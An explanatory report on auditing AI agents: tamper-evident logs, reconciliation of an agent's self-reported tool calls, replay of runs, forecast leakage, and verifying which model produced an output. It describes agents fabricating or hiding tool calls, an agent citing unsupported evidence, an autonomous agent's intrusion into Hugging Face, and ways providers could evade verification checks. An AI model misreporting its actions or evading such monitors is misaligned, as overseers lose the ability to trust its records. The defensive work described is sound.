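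The stored tool results also allow what they call mock replay. The software runs a new model or prompt on an old case, supplies the recorded tool results, and compares the new observations, inferences and verdict with the original ones. Playback, by contrast, does not run a model at all. The manufacturer could use mock replay to see whether a newer model would also have said 70% on 1 March. However, if the new model makes a tool call that the old one never made, the record has no result to return.

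### Checking the agent's account against an independent log

The agent also reports its own tool calls, but here software can check it. Vispute and Kadam describe three recorders that run outside the agent's control:

- A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response.
- A trap in the command shell logs every command before it executes.
- A background process logs every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes.

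The agent can read these logs but can't modify them. After the run, a separate program called the reconciler compares them with the agent's own record. It classes calls that appear only in the independent logs as hidden and calls that appear only in the agent's record as fabricated. It also checks that the tool names and inputs match, which would catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. The result is a fidelity score between 0 and 1. Vispute and Kadam list the score's components, such as the rates of fabricated and hidden calls, but don't say how to weight them.

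The Agent Execution Record is a carefully worked-out design, but there is little evidence yet about how well it performs. No fidelity scores have been reported, and the evaluation is mostly still a plan, although a preliminary deployment informed it. The plan is to run mock replay on 50 incidents, measure storage on 100 investigations, have experts rate the stated intent on 50 randomly chosen steps, and test whether experts agree more often with verdicts in which the agent expressed high confidence.

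### Hash chains, signatures and witnesses

The manufacturer might edit the log before sending it to the customer's agent. The usual protection is a hash chain, which works because it is practically impossible to find different data with the same hash, or fingerprint. A signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, describe a chain for agents that works as follows:

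1. Before the run, an independent server signs an opening entry. It identifies the session, gives the start time and states which kinds of action the log must cover. The hash of this entry is ℓ₀.
2. For each such action, the recorder writes an entry e_j, which names the agent that acted and contains hashes of the action's content. It then computes a link from the entry and the previous link: ℓ_j = Hash(e_j ‖ ℓ_{j−1}), where ‖ means joining the two end to end.
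3. At the end of the run, the server signs the last link, ℓ_N.
4. To verify the log, anyone can recompute every link from the beginning and check both signatures.

If the manufacturer later changes the forecast in the fourth entry from 70% to 40%, the fourth link and every link after it change, so the last link no longer matches the signature. Deleting or moving an entry has the same effect, and the verifier can report where the first mismatch occurs.

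This protection doesn't work if the manufacturer holds the key, because the manufacturer could then change the forecast, recompute all the links and sign the new version. Keita and Homan therefore require that the key belong to an independent service. Their system, K-Veritas, sends this service only hashes, so the service never sees the data.

An outside witness is a simpler arrangement. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source logging program whose developer, Brian Kuan, plans to sell a witness service. The witness periodically stores the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. If it stored a count of 214 and the matching hash on the evening of 1 March, the manufacturer can't later produce a log with a different 214th link. The manufacturer could still change entries added since the witness's last visit, so longer intervals between visits leave more entries open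 to change.

In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), more parties act as witnesses. A separate component must sign every request that an agent makes with its credentials, and each request includes the latest hash from the log. The second supplier would therefore receive a fingerprint of the manufacturer's log with the order. The component also sends a regular signed heartbeat, so switching it off leaves a visible gap. The design is tamper-evident, meaning that it exposes interference by an administrator but can't prevent it.

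Companies also need a common format to read each other's logs. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The format has five types of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. The record must name the model and its provider, and it can name the recording program separately from the agent. A signed envelope protects the whole record. The format has no standard field for temperature or random seed, though implementers can add their own. The document is an individual proposal, and this first version expired on 29 August 2026.

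### An unaltered record can be incomplete

A perfect chain shows that nobody has changed the entries, but an action that never reached the log leaves no broken link. Keita and Homan deal with this in their definition of agent nonrepudiation. The definition starts from a list of actions that the log must cover, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. For every action on the list, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can later do any of the following without the verifier noticing:

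- deny that the action happened, or that this agent performed it;
- claim that its recorded inputs or outputs were different;
- claim that it happened at a different point in the run.

They also require completeness "by construction", meaning that no listed action can take effect before its entry is in the log. Telling the agent to log everything it does isn't enough, because a bug could skip an entry. K-Veritas places its recorder where the agent calls its tools, so an order can't go out until the recorder has written it down. The log can still contain an order that the second supplier never received if the system crashes just after writing the entry.

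The guarantee covers only what is on the list. If the manufacturer lists orders but leaves out web searches, a complete log may not contain the newspaper article. *Agent Authenticator* has a similar limit. Edits to local files need no credentials and don't pass through its signing component, so the agent's own software reports them, and the log marks them as self-reported.

A record can also omit whole runs. One question for the customer's agent was whether the 70% forecast came from the only run or the best of ten. For scientific experiments, K-Veritas registers every run when it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and includes the total in the final report. A similar count for the purchasing agent would answer much of the question, but it would miss runs made outside the recorder.

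Even a complete log of the agent's behaviour leaves out what the people around it did. Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, recorded about 800 exchanges between 35 students and an AI assistant over four programming assignments. In 37 of the 140 combinations of student and assignment, the assistant's log was empty. The log could not show whether those students were doing well without help or were stuck and never asked, so the researchers had to look at the students' code to find out. In the purchasing case, the agent's log would similarly leave out whether a manager read the forecast before the order went out, and what that manager did about it.

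### A complete record can be false

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each company sign the records of its own agents' actions. A signature proves that the company committed itself to the account, but the paper notes that it "does not prove the action happened". According to *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), an attacker who controls the software that runs an agent can produce false records that pass every signature check. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes linking each entry to a recent hardware measurement of the machine that produced it. This makes it harder to swap the software unnoticed, but the software may still record events incorrectly.

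Vispute and Kadam's own example contains an observation that the tool's result doesn't support. At the first step, their agent looks up the database's network name, gets back three addresses, and records that all three are "responding". But a name lookup returns addresses without contacting the machines behind them. In its final verdict, the agent still cites this step as evidence that all the machines were reachable, and so rules out a network fault. The reconciler would find nothing wrong, because the agent did make exactly the call it reported.

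The best evidence for an action usually comes from the other party to it. If the second supplier's signed log also contains the order, the customer's agent no longer has to rely on the manufacturer alone.

Neither log would show that anyone at the manufacturer wanted this particular order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes proving that the holder of a key signed something, which is routine, from proving that a person understood and intended the specific result, which is an open problem. A manager may have approved the instruction "keep the parts in stock", which the model then turned into an order with the second supplier. The paper argues that more cryptography can't solve the second problem. Either a person has to approve each important action, or someone has to prove formally that the action falls within the original instruction.

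### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs are for identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring how it operates in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*).

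The article specifies log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. Those logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't mention prompts, model versions or reasons. It also doesn't require signatures, hash chains or witnesses. A company could probably comply even if an outsider couldn't reconstruct a run from its logs.

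The requirement does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Buying parts isn't one of the uses in Annex III, so the manufacturer can most likely decide for itself what to log.

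### Privacy and storage

Storage is the smaller problem. Vispute and Kadam estimate that saving a full checkpoint at every step of a stylised ten-step investigation takes about 560 KB, compared with 25 to 130 KB for an Agent Execution Record. Much of the saving probably has little to do with their format, because each checkpoint repeats everything before it. If every step adds the same amount, ten checkpoints hold 55 steps' worth of data, so each step adds about 10 KB. An ordinary log that stores each step once would need about 100 KB. Even at 130 KB per investigation, a company running 500 a day would fill only about 24 GB a year, although copies of large databases would add to that.

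Reading an agent's logs can take more work than keeping them. Zorz reports that an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days when it broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A person reviewing one action a minute would need about twelve days without a break to get through them. Investigators could retrieve only some of that agent's logs.

Privacy is a harder problem because the details needed to reconstruct a run are often sensitive. Birkholz and colleagues note that messages and tool results may contain personal data and reasoning text may contain confidential information. They recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, and the AI Act's minimum is six, but data protection law pushes companies to keep as little as they can. Deleting records can also break a hash chain. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*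 (2026) requires companies to keep enough of the chain for others to verify it, but leaves the method to whoever builds the system.

A common compromise is to put only hashes in the chain and store the content elsewhere. Halo-record similarly keeps a hash and a redacted summary of each value. The manufacturer could then show the customer's agent one ledger entry and prove that it was in the log, without revealing the rest. However, plain hashes don't hide values that have few possibilities. A forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each value before hashing prevents this.

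If the manufacturer later deletes the article and the ledger but keeps their hashes, the chain will still verify. Anyone who has another copy of the article can confirm that it is the one the agent read, but nobody can rerun the agent from the hashes alone.

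## What do two parties have to share to run the agent again?

To rerun the purchasing agent's forecast, the customer's agent needs the newspaper article and the ledger themselves, not just their hashes. It also needs the rest of the execution context, including things few people would think of as evidence, such as the purchasing agent's notes and the date on its clock.

### The parts of an execution context

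The right-hand column of this table gives examples of what could happen to the purchasing agent in April if nobody had fixed that part in March.

| Part | How to fix it | What could happen otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Hash the weights or, for a hosted model, record the exact dated version | The same general name now leads to a different model |
| Serving software | Record its version and settings, and the type of chip | Rounding differences change some tokens |
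| System prompt (the standing instructions) | Save the full text | A revised instruction makes the agent more cautious |
| Tools | Keep the same versions of all programs and libraries | A query fails or returns the ledger in another order |
| Retrieved documents | Save copies | The newspaper has corrected its article |
| Memory | Copy the agent's notes from before the run | The notes now mention that the delivery was late |
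| Permissions | List what the agent could read and do, and use a test account | The agent can't open the ledger, or it places a second order |
| Clock | Supply the original date and time | A delivery due in two weeks now looks overdue |
| Random seed | Record it with the temperature and other sampling settings | The software picks different tokens |

Khatchadourian adds two easily forgotten parts: the code that extracts a decision from the model's text and the rule that determines when the agent stops. Khatchadourian also recommends recording both the requested settings and the settings the harness actually sent to the provider.

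System prompts need care because a provider can change them without changing the model's weights. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its system prompt reportedly included information about the US presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2024.

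An agent's notes can also have a large effect on its behavior. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) ran forecasting agents through three months of replayed news. Some agents came to treat lessons in their own notes as established facts and made overconfident mistakes as a result. A rerun that starts with an empty memory therefore tests a somewhat different agent.

### Containers and reproducible builds

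Software developers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents. Most people download programs in compiled form, and they can't tell from reading the published source code whether the download was built from it. Someone may have tampered with the server that compiled the program. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical copy. A sceptic can then compile the program, hash the result and compare it with the hash of the download, without having to trust the developer or judge whether two programs are similar enough. Matching hashes show that the download corresponds to the published source code, though that code may still be unsafe.

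Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposes extending the practice to AI models, which is much harder. A model's weights depend on the training code, the data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software libraries and the hardware. Hatta notes that even if a developer publishes all of these details, someone else may not get identical weights. Rerunning an agent doesn't require retraining its model, however, so the two parties can treat the weights as a finished file and check that their copies match.

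For the harness and the tools, the usual solution is a container, which packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs. The container system Docker builds containers from a short recipe called a Dockerfile. Sharing only the Dockerfile is risky, because the build may fail or produce a different container. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build 2,000 public projects that had a Dockerfile, and only 56% produced a container. Of these, just 2.7% were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt. Changing the build system's configuration raised this to about 21%. Many of the remaining differences came from developers' choices, such as leaving log files in the container or not specifying the exact version of a library.

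These figures matter more to an auditor than to someone who only wants the agent to run. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) distinguishes bitwise identity from functional equivalence. A container that differs only in a timestamp will probably work as before. The manufacturer can avoid most of these problems by sending the finished container and its hash instead of the build instructions. But the container won't include a model that runs on a provider's servers, or the web pages the agent searched.

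### Playback with agrepl

agrepl is an open-source program that records an agent's dealings with the outside world and plays them back. As Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, describes it, the program works in four steps:

1. During the original run, a proxy sits between the agent and the network. It saves every request to a model or outside service, along with the response.
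2. During playback, the harness runs again and sends its requests as usual. agrepl computes a key from each request and looks up the recorded response.
3. The rerun has no access to the outside network, so it can't call a model or place an order.
4. agrepl compares the two runs and separates meaningful differences in the web traffic from noise.

The user doesn't have to change the agent's code, and a colleague can download the recording and replay it on another machine. Mudasiru tested 250 replays over five workloads. Replay fidelity was full (1.0), and the median time per step fell by 98.3%.

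The steps are faster because playback doesn't run the model. agrepl's documentation describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution." Playback would be just as perfect if the manufacturer had secretly used a cheaper model than the one it named, or if someone had changed the forecast in the recording to 40% and adjusted the later requests to match.

Playback is still a useful test of the harness. If a developer has rewritten the purchasing agent's prompt since March, the harness will send a request that doesn't match any recorded one, showing where the two versions differ. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a system that, like Chawla and Koul's, can switch from playback to live execution partway through a run. The system checks the position and content of each replayed request, and its guarantee covers only the replayed part. The harness must also behave deterministically when given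 the recorded responses, and someone must restore any outside state that matters. If the March order is still in the purchasing system, for example, the agent starts from a different state.

A proposed standard for coding agents keeps the model's recorded choices but reruns the tools. Under this standard, a trajectory (the full log of what the agent read, edited and ran) is execution-reproducible if it passes two tests. Replaying the recorded edits on the original code must produce exactly the files that the developers saved, and repeating every recorded command must give byte-identical output. This can catch problems that agrepl can't, such as invented test results in the log. A failed command can also show that the run depended on something outside the log, such as an installed package.

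The standard works better for code than for purchasing, where repeating a command might buy the parts twice. Like agrepl, it never runs the model, so a person could write the edits by hand, log them as an agent's work and pass both tests.

### Rerunning a forecast with the evidence of its date

Forecasts are the hardest claims to rerun because the answer eventually becomes public. If the supplier goes bankrupt in April, an agent that searches the news in May will find the bankruptcy and use it to forecast a late delivery. A fair rerun needs the evidence that was available on 1 March and a model that has not learned the outcome. The original model with the saved documents meets both conditions. A rerun may not meet them if the agent has to search again or the original model is no longer available.

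Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of late delivery scores 0.09 if the delivery is late and 0.49 if it is on time. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The easy way to recreate old evidence is with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this on about 390 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A language model graded the pages and agreed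 with human graders on 76% of a sample.

The later information got through in several ways:

- A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023.
- A 2016 article had a list of related stories, one of which reported a missile launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered the question of whether one would start by 2024.

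El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It scored 0.242 with clean pages, almost the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. The test used 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer, so the average effect over all questions is probably smaller.

Even with the leaky pages removed, the order of the search results can reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently in the results, though it became world-famous only during the pandemic. The choice of questions can also leak information. Queen Elizabeth would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test written in 2025 can ask whether she would live to 100 only because the answer is already known to be no.

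### Frozen collections of web pages

A safer method is to save the pages before anyone knows the outcome. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 1,417 questions from October 2025, with about 10,000 saved pages per question. FutureSearch, the company that built the collection, has since produced an edition with 2,386 questions.

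Two parties who use the same frozen pages can still get different forecasts. Liptay and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 answer 200 difficult questions eight times each. On 38% of the questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50%. Search may add to the variation from sampling. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that the search tool for these frozen collections takes live Google rankings and then drops pages outside the collection, so the same query can return different results on different days.

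Wang and colleagues' own system, FABench, ranks pages using only its archive of about 20.1 million news captures from before 1 July 2026, so the same query always returns the same results. Because every archive has gaps, agents can also search the live web. Another model checks each live page before the agent sees it and withholds any page with later information or an unclear date. In tests that used only the web search, it withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. Live search makes the research more realistic but harder to repeat, because an exact rerun requires a saved copy of whatever the search returned.

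The reviewer does not see the question or its answer, because knowing the answer could lead it to remove legitimate evidence. Wang and colleagues describe such a case from *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), whose filter had access to the answer. The filter withheld a forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. A real forecaster could have read that page, so removing it left worse evidence than was available at the time.

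### Models that have learned the outcome

A perfect archive doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after their October 2025 question date.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 questions and found that they scored better on questions resolved before their training ended than on later ones. Instructing the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of this gap. Their written reasoning gave little sign of the problem. Models trained to reason at length wrote reasoning free of later facts 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger gap than the other models.

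Some of that gap may come from legitimate information rather than leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that a model has more information about the period just before its training ended, which should help it forecast events around then. They tested five leading models on questions resolved after the end of training, whose outcomes the models could not have memorised. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't distinguish leaked answers from this advantage or from skill. That requires outside information, such as a comparable model that was not trained on the outcomes.

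The same caution applies to a result in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents. It reports a study in which the agents' Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by 51 to 62 percent after the period covered by the models' training data. Leakage could explain much of the fall, but so could legitimate knowledge going out of date.

Even a partial leak can seriously distort a score. Zhang and Stadie model the leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast H and the outcome Y:

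P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here w is the share of the answer that the model has absorbed. The error is multiplied by 1 − w, so the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². Absorbing half the answer removes 75% of the Brier score. Suppose a newer model that had absorbed none of the answer would have given a 40% chance of late delivery, and the delivery was late. That forecast scores 0.36. With w = 0.5, the model answers 70% and scores 0.09. Someone who reran the purchasing agent with this model would get the original 70% and might take the match as confirmation.

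To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on news-style documents that were the same except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. That copy's Brier score was better by about 0.01 with one such document per question and by 0.063 with 64. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overstated the effect on the hardest questions.

One precaution is to use only questions from after the model's training cutoff. Paleka and colleagues warn that published cutoff dates are not guarantees, and suggest leaving a gap of a few months or, to be strict, using the model's release date instead. *FutureSim*'s best agent ran on GPT-5.5, which has a documented cutoff of December 2025. The agent's top answer was right on 25% of 330 questions, but these resolved from January to March 2026, which left almost no gap. Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-5.5's apparent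 leakage stops at about the documented cutoff, which is some reassurance.

Another option is to train models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models whose training data ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents similar models with open weights and describes their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what one could have forecast. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters each, far fewer than the models behind most agents. They can show that an event was predictable without hindsight, but not what the purchasing agent's own model would have answered.

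### Models that change or retire

Using the original model avoids the hindsight problem, but its provider may have withdrawn it. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 articles from two leading software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to provide the code and data for a rerun. Only five of the 18 could be run. Two of the five reproduced in part, and three did not reproduce.

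In one study, GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. Angermeir and colleagues reran the experiment 15 times and got a 95% range of 46% to 55%. The original article didn't specify the version of GPT-4, so they had to choose one. The original figure may have been right for a different version, but nobody can tell from the article.

Another study had proposed a way to improve a model's summaries of code. In a rerun, possibly with a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method did worse than its baseline for Python and PHP. This result would have changed the study's practical advice.

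Retired models affected at least four of the 18 studies, while missing files and unspecified library versions affected six each. The manufacturer can prevent the last two problems by sharing a tested container, but it can't keep a provider's model in service. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect the outputs of a dated version, though Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well this promise holds in practice.

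### When weights, data or credentials have to stay private

If the purchasing agent uses a commercial model, the manufacturer doesn't have the weights either. The customer can still send the recorded prompts to the same dated version through the provider and check whether the answers are near 70%. An exact match is unlikely without control over the serving software, including whether its arithmetic is batch-invariant. Once the provider retires the version, the customer can only use playback, or mock replay with a newer model whose training data may include the outcome.

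A confidential ledger is less of an obstacle, because an auditor could rerun the agent at the manufacturer, where the data is, and report only the result. Hatta proposes a public version of this, in which independent organisations rerun AI systems and publish hashes of the outputs, checking samples where a full rerun would cost too much. The customer could also test the agent on an invented ledger. That would show how the agent treats late deliveries in general, but not whether the real ledger supported 70%.

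The manufacturer should never share the credentials for its purchasing system. Neither playback nor mock replay, which runs the model live against recorded tool results, needs them. A recording of network traffic used for playback may still contain passwords or keys, which someone has to remove before sharing it. For mock replay, Khatchadourian calls for an explicit rule for tool calls that have no match in the record. If the rerun requests a ledger page that the March run never opened, stopping is probably the fairest choice, because any invented reply would become evidence for the new forecast.

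## How can an outsider check which model produced the output?

Suppose the manufacturer sends the customer's agent its full log for 1 March, including the article, the ledger, the prompts and the 70% forecast. A signature shows who vouches for the log, but not whether the named model produced the forecast. Inference verification means checking that an output came from the stated model with the stated settings.

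The manufacturer may not know which model produced the output either, especially if it buys access through a reseller. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model, or a quantised one, which stores each weight in fewer bits and is usually a little less accurate. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the developer's own weights. Providers can also alter a model's output by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens. It went unnoticed for weeks, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

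### Honest noise or a real departure

The simplest check is to run the model again and compare the text. This works if both sides have the same chip and deterministic software. Otherwise rounding noise changes some tokens even when everyone is honest, so a mismatch proves little. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat verification as a statistical test between two hypotheses:

- The provider followed the specification (weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed), and all differences are harmless numerical noise.
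- The provider departed from the specification in some way.

The verifier runs the stated model on hardware it trusts and measures how much honest runs differ from each other. It sets a threshold from these differences and flags a provider whose output differs from the trusted runs by more than the threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller departures but also wrongly flags honest providers more often.

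### Token-DiFR

Token-DiFR, short for "token divergence from reference", is the main method that Karvonen and colleagues proposed in November 2025. It relies on the way most modern servers, including vLLM, pick tokens. Instead of computing probabilities and drawing a number between 0 and 1, these servers add random noise to every logit and choose the token with the highest total:

z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

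Here ℓ_i is the token's logit, T is the temperature and g_i is noise from the Gumbel distribution. Gumbel noise gives each token exactly its softmax probability of being chosen. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the noise.

The check has four steps:

1. The provider generates its answer as usual, with a seed that the verifier also knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the claimed answer together through its own copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position.
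3. At each position, the verifier regenerates the noise, computes the totals and finds the token it would have chosen.
4. The score for that position is the total of the verifier's token minus the total of the claimed token.

If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens, first capping very large ones so that a few outliers don't dominate.

For example, suppose the temperature is 1 and tokens A and B have logits of 5.0 and 4.8. The seed gives A noise of 0.3 and B noise of 0.6, so their totals are 5.3 and 5.4 and the verifier picks B. If the provider claimed A, the score is the difference between the totals, 0.1. Rounding could easily explain that, because a slightly different logit on the provider's chip would have put A ahead. If the provider claimed a third token, C, with a total of 1.2, the score is 4.2. In honest runs of Llama 3.1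 8B, only about one token in 100,000 had a score that high, not counting tokens that the verifier's sampling settings excluded.

The seed normally leaves only one correct token at each position, or two or three when the totals are close. Without it, the verifier could not reject either A or B, since both are likely tokens.

In an ordinary rerun, one changed token can change the rest of the text. Token-DiFR avoids this because the verifier always continues from the provider's text, not its own. Processing a finished text also takes less server time than generating one. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it is often three to five times as fast.

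### How much text the check needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 2,000 prompts, with honest set-ups and deliberately wrong ones. In general, more than 98% of honest tokens matched the verifier's choice exactly. These are the match rates for two of the models, with a verifier that used an H200 GPU and vLLM:

| What the provider ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
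| Stated settings, same set-up as the verifier | 99% | 99.9% |
| Stated settings, older A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Stated settings, different serving software | 99% | 95% |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the model usually assigns nearly all the probability to one token. A single token is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier has to combine many.

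The usual measure of such a test is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC of 0.9993. On a stricter version of the measure, which counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, it scored 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.0000 with 1,000. Storing only the key-value cache in 8 bits is a subtler change, and detecting it equally well took 10,000 tokens.

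The figure "70%" is only a few tokens long, so the verifier would also need the rest of the purchasing agent's output. Even then, the average score is weak evidence about any one token. Changing "70" to "40" in an otherwise genuine text would barely move the average. The score at that position might be large, but it might also be small if the model had given "40" almost as high a probability as "70".

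Results were weaker when the provider's hardware or software differed from the verifier's. With identical set-ups, Token-DiFR could use a few thousand tokens to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Once the honest baseline included several kinds of hardware, the standard score no longer detected this change. HuggingFace's software, the other serving software in the table, caused differences about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main baseline. They say that users have to decide whether such differences are acceptable, though accepting them makes cheating easier.

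Token-DiFR is harder to evade than cross-entropy, a simpler score that measures how improbable the claimed tokens are under the reference model. A quantised model's text is slightly less probable on average, but a provider can hide this by lowering the temperature, which makes the text more predictable. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, cross-entropy did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked well.

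Anyone with the weights can test a public service at temperature zero without a shared seed, because there is no sampling noise to reproduce. Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's output was close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A failed check therefore shows that something differs from the specification, but the difference may be harmless. A provider could also pass the check by serving the real model only for temperature-zero requests.

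A manufacturer that chooses its own seed could run the agent with ten seeds, keep the forecast it likes best and still pass the check, because the agent really did produce that forecast with the declared seed. The manufacturer can't do this if the customer supplies the seed, or a random number from which both sides derive it.

### Activation fingerprints

A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. These contain far more information than the token itself, and quantising the model changes them slightly even when it still picks the same token as the original. A provider can record a compressed version of the activations, called a fingerprint, for the verifier to compare with its own.

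TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025) records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer. In Activation-DiFR, the second method from Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random projection, a matrix that reduces thousands of activations to a short list of, for example, 8 or 32 numbers. The score is the distance between the provider's list and the verifier's. Random projections approximately preserve distances, so activations that are far apart usually produce lists that are far apart.

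Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B from only two tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. It sent 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Neither method needs a shared sampling seed.

A matching activation fingerprint doesn't show that the model wrote the text. Suppose an employee of the manufacturer types "There is a 40% chance of late delivery", feeds the sentence through the genuine model and records the activations. The verifier's copy of the model will produce the same activations from that sentence, because they depend only on the text and the weights. The fingerprint therefore matches even though a person wrote the sentence. Karvonen and colleagues call such a match a proof of "reconstructability" rather than "generation authenticity". Token-DiFR would probably catch the employee, because the typed words would often differ from the ones the model would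 generate with the given seed.

A provider could do the same with a small model's text. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) argues that the provider would still have to run the real model to produce the trace, and so would use as much computing as an honest provider. Karvonen and colleagues make the same argument, but it seems somewhat too strong given their own estimate that reading a text is several times more efficient than writing one. Having a small model write and a large model only read could still take less computing than having the large model write.

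The provider must also commit to the fingerprint before it learns which tokens the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could run the real model for those tokens alone. In the paper on committed traces, the provider therefore sends a single hash that fixes the trace at every position before the verifier chooses which positions to check.

### Statistical tests on a service's answers

Without the provider's help, a customer can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare many answers from each. Gao and colleagues call this model equality testing. They measure how similar answers are within each set and between the two sets. If answers are clearly less similar between the sets than within them, the two sources probably have different output distributions.

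Another method, from Zhu and colleagues, ranks one answer from the service against about 100 from the reference model. If the service is running the reference model, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this method cannot reliably tell an 8-bit version of a model from the original.

Bruckner uses much shorter answers. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own favourites when asked for "a random number between 1 and 100". Bruckner put ten such requests, including random letters, cities and coin flips, to 165 models in four languages, collecting about 326,000 responses for $34.44. With all 40 combinations of request and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or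 about 120 one-word answers, the rate was 10.6%.

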